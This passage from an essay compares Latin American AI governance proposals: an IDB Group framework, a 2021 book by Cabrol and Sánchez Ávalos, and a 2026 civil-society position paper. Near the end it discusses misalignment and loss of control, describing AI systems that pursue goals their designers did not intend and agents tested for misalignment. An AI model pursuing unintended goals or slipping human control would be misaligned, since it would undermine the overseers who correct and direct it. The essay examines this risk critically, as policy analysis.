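Vargas and colleagues take much the same position in the IDB Group's framework. They recommend common regional rules on data protection, intellectual property and ethics, fitted to local conditions and aligned with global standards. The three pillars of their plan are institutions and governance, data and infrastructure, and people. Cabrol contributed to the framework, and its plan matches what he said about connectivity and training in his 2025 talk. The framework also puts more emphasis on speed than the 2021 book. Vargas and colleagues call for "rapid and responsible" adoption and describe policies to bring it about as urgent, whereas Cabrol and Sánchez Ávalos warn that a technology is not good just because it is new, or necessary just because it is easy.

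The region's legal protections are still incomplete. According to the framework, 17 of the IDB's 26 borrowing countries had passed personal data laws as of January 2025, but only five of those laws dealt specifically with automated decisions. Some countries had not set up the authority that their law required. The book describes an older protection in several countries, where the constitution requires institutions to justify granting or refusing a social service, and people can challenge the decision. Brazil had a broad AI bill that combined binding duties for high-risk uses with looser guidance for the rest, but it was still a draft when Levy Yeyati wrote in November 2025.

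### What civil society asked for in 2026

In July 2026 a group of civil society organisations and universities took a tougher line at the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. Their position paper, Globethics' *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026), drew on 30 organisations, including some from ten countries in the region. It still listed immature regulation among the region's weaknesses. The paper cites an index of AI and democratic values on which countries range from 10 points for Uruguay to 3 for Venezuela, which suggests that a common rule would be hard to enforce evenly.

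The signatories agree with Cabrol and Sánchez Ávalos that ethical codes are not enough and that developers should not assess their own systems. But they want to ban seven kinds of system, without exceptions for any purpose or user. These include lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring, mass biometric surveillance and predictive policing based on profiles. They would also ban systems that decide a person's credit, job or benefits without meaningful human oversight, transparency and a way to appeal. The 2021 book criticises face recognition in Buenos Aires at length but mainly recommends limits and public scrutiny. The bank is even further from the signatories' position on policing, since Vargas and colleagues list better allocation of police among the benefits of AI. Sending patrols to a district differs from profiling a person, although both may rely on the same biased arrest records.

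The signatories ask for "technological sovereignty", meaning computing power, trained people and testing laboratories within the region. Yet they also urge governments to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and they would let countries align their rules only if nobody's protection fell. They evidently think the region can have a say in the rules and still adopt a good one from elsewhere. Their proposal for laboratories whose results every country accepts would also ease the shortage of regulators if governments paid for it, but the region receives only 1.12% of the world's investment in AI.

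### Risks that Cabrol leaves out

The position paper describes problems that are missing from the book's chapter on rules and from the summary of Cabrol's 2025 talk. Latin Americans label training data and moderate harmful content, often without job protection or psychological support. Data centres use land, energy and water in places that are already short of water. The signatories also worry about indigenous languages, since the leading models are trained mostly on English. Cabrol's idea of AI tutors for excluded groups depends on good support for these languages, because a tutor that works poorly in Quechua won't help a child who speaks little Spanish.

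Cabrol and Sánchez Ávalos describe the fear that AI will take control of the world and end the human race as a distorted perception. They argue that AI is neither bad in itself nor morally aware, and that its decisions come from the information used to train it and the many small choices of its designers. AI, they write, is a set of algorithms that humans train and use, responsibly or not, rather than the scheming computer of the *Terminator* films.

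This answers the film better than it answers the more serious worry about misalignment, in which a system pursues something its designers did not intend. Misalignment requires neither malice nor consciousness. The authors' premise supports the concern, because nobody may have chosen the behaviour that emerges from data and countless small choices. They accept that people can build bias into a machine without meaning to. They also describe the Boeing 737 Max, in which automatic software pushed down the airliner's nose and the pilots didn't know how to switch it off. That software followed a fixed rule and did not learn from data, but the case shows that people can lose control of a machine that has no ambitions.

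In 2021 a book about welfare services could reasonably focus first on biased records and surveillance, because the systems that ministries were considering mostly produced scores. By late 2026 AI models work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and outside evaluators test them for misalignment. These changes don't make a takeover likely, but they are a reason to test for loss of control, and nothing in the book's argument justifies skipping those tests.

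The IDB Group's position had shifted slightly by January 2025. Vargas and colleagues include misalignment in an annex of technical risks, giving the example of a system that maximises a company's profits and neglects ethics. They use "control" risk for a different problem, malicious people using AI to manipulate the public. Like Cabrol, the civil society groups put present harms first, but Globethics also records their demand for human oversight and clear accountability for the most advanced models and for agents.
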